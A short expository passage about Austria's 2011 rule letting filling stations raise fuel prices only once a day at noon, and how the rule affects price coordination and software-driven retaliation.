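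In 2011 Austria restricted filling stations to one price increase a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. This is the closest a government has come to limiting a computing capability, in this case speed, though it applies to people as well as machines. The rule makes it harder for stations to raise prices step by step while watching whether rivals follow. It does not slow retaliation, because a station's software can still match a rival's price cut within minutes.
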